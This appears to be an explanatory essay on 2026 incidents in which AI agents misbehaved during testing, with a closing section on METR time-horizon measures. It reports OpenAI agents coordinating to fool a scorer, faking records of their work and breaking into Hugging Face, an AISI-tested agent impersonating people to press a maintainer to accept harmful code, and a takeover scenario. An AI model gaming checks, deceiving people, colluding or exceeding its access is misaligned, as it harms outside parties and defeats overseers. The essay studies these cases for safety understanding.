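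So the agents' main goal was the score, not the assigned task. They knew they were supposed to use a particular weakness, yet they spent days avoiding it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

OpenAI's technical report traces part of this to training. In one earlier exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Reviews of past training showed that cheating and out-of-bounds probing both became more common as training went on. Training probably reinforced these tricks because they worked, as with the baseless lawsuit.

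### How skilled was the plan?

During the attack, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, which takes expert skill. But human security researchers find such flaws for a living, and OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups. Every plan described in the published accounts looks like one that a good team of specialists could have found in a few months.

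The strategy was also poor in one important respect, because it rested on a mistaken belief about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on elaborate deceptions and broke into another company. A person who had read the same paper might have believed the same thing, and the belief was hard to test because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer. But a superhuman strategist would presumably have given more weight to the possibility that the check did not exist.

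The agents were more reluctant to stop than people are. Cohen's reassuring description of human optimizers in 2019 included the words "lazy" and "conservative", and these agents were neither. A human employee given an impossible test would eventually report that it was broken and move on, but OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up on a test. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Of the 898 tests, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, probably because many of them were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tests the agents discussed.

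Neither side of the disagreement between Cohen and Krueger fully accounts for this. Humans could seemingly have come up with each of the agents' plans, but the agents lacked one of the limits that make human planning safe. Krueger worried that an AI trained to imitate humans might fail to learn such limits from its data. Here the more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for continuing until something works.

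### What number and cooperation added

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments on the scorer could only begin after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could not use the results. Other experiments risked ruining the test of the agent that ran them. Agents with little time left volunteered for these experiments, sometimes under heavy pressure from other agents, and the results went to the whole group.

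Projects also outlasted the agents that began them. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same test and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents developed rules about who could change shared files, and eventually found a way to sign their messages so that others could not impersonate them.

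Each of these agents had its own test to pass, which might have led them to compete, but they mostly cooperated, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of them benefiting from the others' work without contributing. One reason may be that any trick for fooling the scorer would help them all. Another is that OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and the habit spread to settings where nobody had asked for it. This suggests that copies can cooperate out of shared habit even when they don't share a goal.

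The agents' cooperation was far from perfect. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others overwrote shared files or predicted events from patterns that turned out not to exist. Large groups of agents spread errors as well as discoveries, as the shared mistake about the scorer shows.

The agents' failure to raise the alarm is less comforting. If imitators copy ordinary people, some should refuse to join a plot and others should report it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined. Many wrote that joining was outside their task or ethically doubtful. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it", which is the kind of excuse a person might make. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher and ask for access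 to data, because it considered this social engineering. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

Human oversight also did not work as Cohen had imagined when he called the operators' position a dictator's dream. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the tests did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after it had ended. Records existed that would have revealed the attack, but nobody had read them in time.

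### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge in late July, with internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside the test, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are unreliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left behind.

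In the most serious case, that agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

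The plan was again a human one, since fraudsters have long invented colleagues and customers to vouch for them. An attentive person saw through it. Unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, the agent's goal appeared to be the assigned task. AISI thinks the agent kept looking for ways to solve the challenge, and that some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", as in stories where a genie grants the wish as spoken, but by means the person never wanted.

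The agent's motive is harder to judge for two reasons. First, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the test. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to succeed properly. Second, AISI does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought it was in an exercise, it may have been willing to deceive only an invented person, though that would not have made the maintainer any safer.

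Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation's findings of more cases came out on the same day as AISI's. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. It also reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish what motives lay behind the worst incidents and how training produced those motives.

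However, incidents in security tests are a biased sample, because the tests ask models to break into things, often with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. But if one run in 100 went wrong before, a hundredfold drop would still leave about 100 incidents in a million runs.

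### Why none of these was an attempted takeover

The agents' goals in these cases were much narrower than control over humanity. In the blackmail scenario, the models' goal was to stop one executive from shutting them down. At AISI, the agents' goal was to solve a puzzle. At OpenAI, it was to get a passing score, and the agents pursued Hugging Face only as long as it seemed that it might help. The coordinator that had inherited the first agent's notes seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the other agents found no link between it and the test machines.

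Goals of this kind end too soon for a takeover to be worthwhile, but they can give an agent reasons to seek power on a smaller scale. The agents at OpenAI acquired passwords, internet access and administrative control of an internal service because these looked useful within the week.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had successfully faked. The faked entries that could be found were small, obvious tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about deceiving human investigators. An agent planning a takeover would have cared more about deceiving the humans than the scorer. The investigators can't rule out better-hidden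 deception, especially since the AI that searched for it may have been biased.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, nonetheless wrote in a personal post that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she expects agents to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gain control of the company as people handed more of the work to AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

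Cotra's percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. A reader of her post suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information was one way to do that. This is probably right about July, and Cotra herself says the agents were not pursuing a long-term plan. But her argument depends on whether later agents have a goal that outlasts a single test, such as the success of the group. Some of the July agents already wrote of helping the "collective" with no benefit to their own tests. Nobody knows whether that was a lasting motive or a phrase that suited the occasion, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main model before the investigators could question it.

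No step in her scenario clearly requires superhuman planning. Each requires patience, secrecy and many cooperating copies, and the agents in July had the last of these.

### How far ahead can current models work?

The most widely used measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tested models on the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that is equivalent to

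P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is ten hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 91 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of tasks that take two and a half hours, and 9 percent of hundred-hour tasks.

METR's estimate for the best model was about one hour in early 2025 and more than ten hours a year later. The later figures have very wide margins of error because METR has few tasks that long. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and usually an automatic check, and nobody is trying to stop the model from succeeding.

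A model's time horizon measures how much work it can get through before it makes a mistake it can't recover from, not how far ahead it plans. A model can reach a longer horizon by carrying out each step more reliably, without planning any better. The length of a task doesn't show how much foresight it needs. If an office manager spends two weeks entering 5,000 old invoices into a new system, she needs almost no foresight. Deciding whether to sign a lease may take her an afternoon and commit the company for ten years.

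The measure also can't show superhuman planning, because it is based on how long tasks take people. A model that succeeded at every task would have matched what skilled people can do, perhaps much faster, but the result wouldn't show whether it could find a plan that they could not.

AI models have outperformed the best people on some tests. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. But the teams had only five hours, and with a week, the best team could quite possibly have solved the last problem too. In that case, the models' advantage would be speed.

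*RE-Bench* (2024), an older set of tests also from METR, shows why the time allowed matters. It compared AI agents with human experts on seven problems in AI research. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, and current ones would do much better. But comparing scores at several time limits is the right way to tell speed from quality, and few high scores since then have come with a similar comparison.

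High scores also come from problems with a definite answer. A strategy for gaining power would have to work against people who respond to it, using information that is incomplete and sometimes false. The agents in July had trouble with this. They were excellent at finding weaknesses in software, where an attempt works or fails within seconds, but poor at judging what the people at OpenAI had done with the scorer.

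Programs already plan better than any person in chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Developers could build similar practice for parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, and security tests with automatic scoring come fairly close to it. Such practice is much harder to build for the parts that depend on how governments, companies and crowds would react, because nobody can observe those reactions millions of times.
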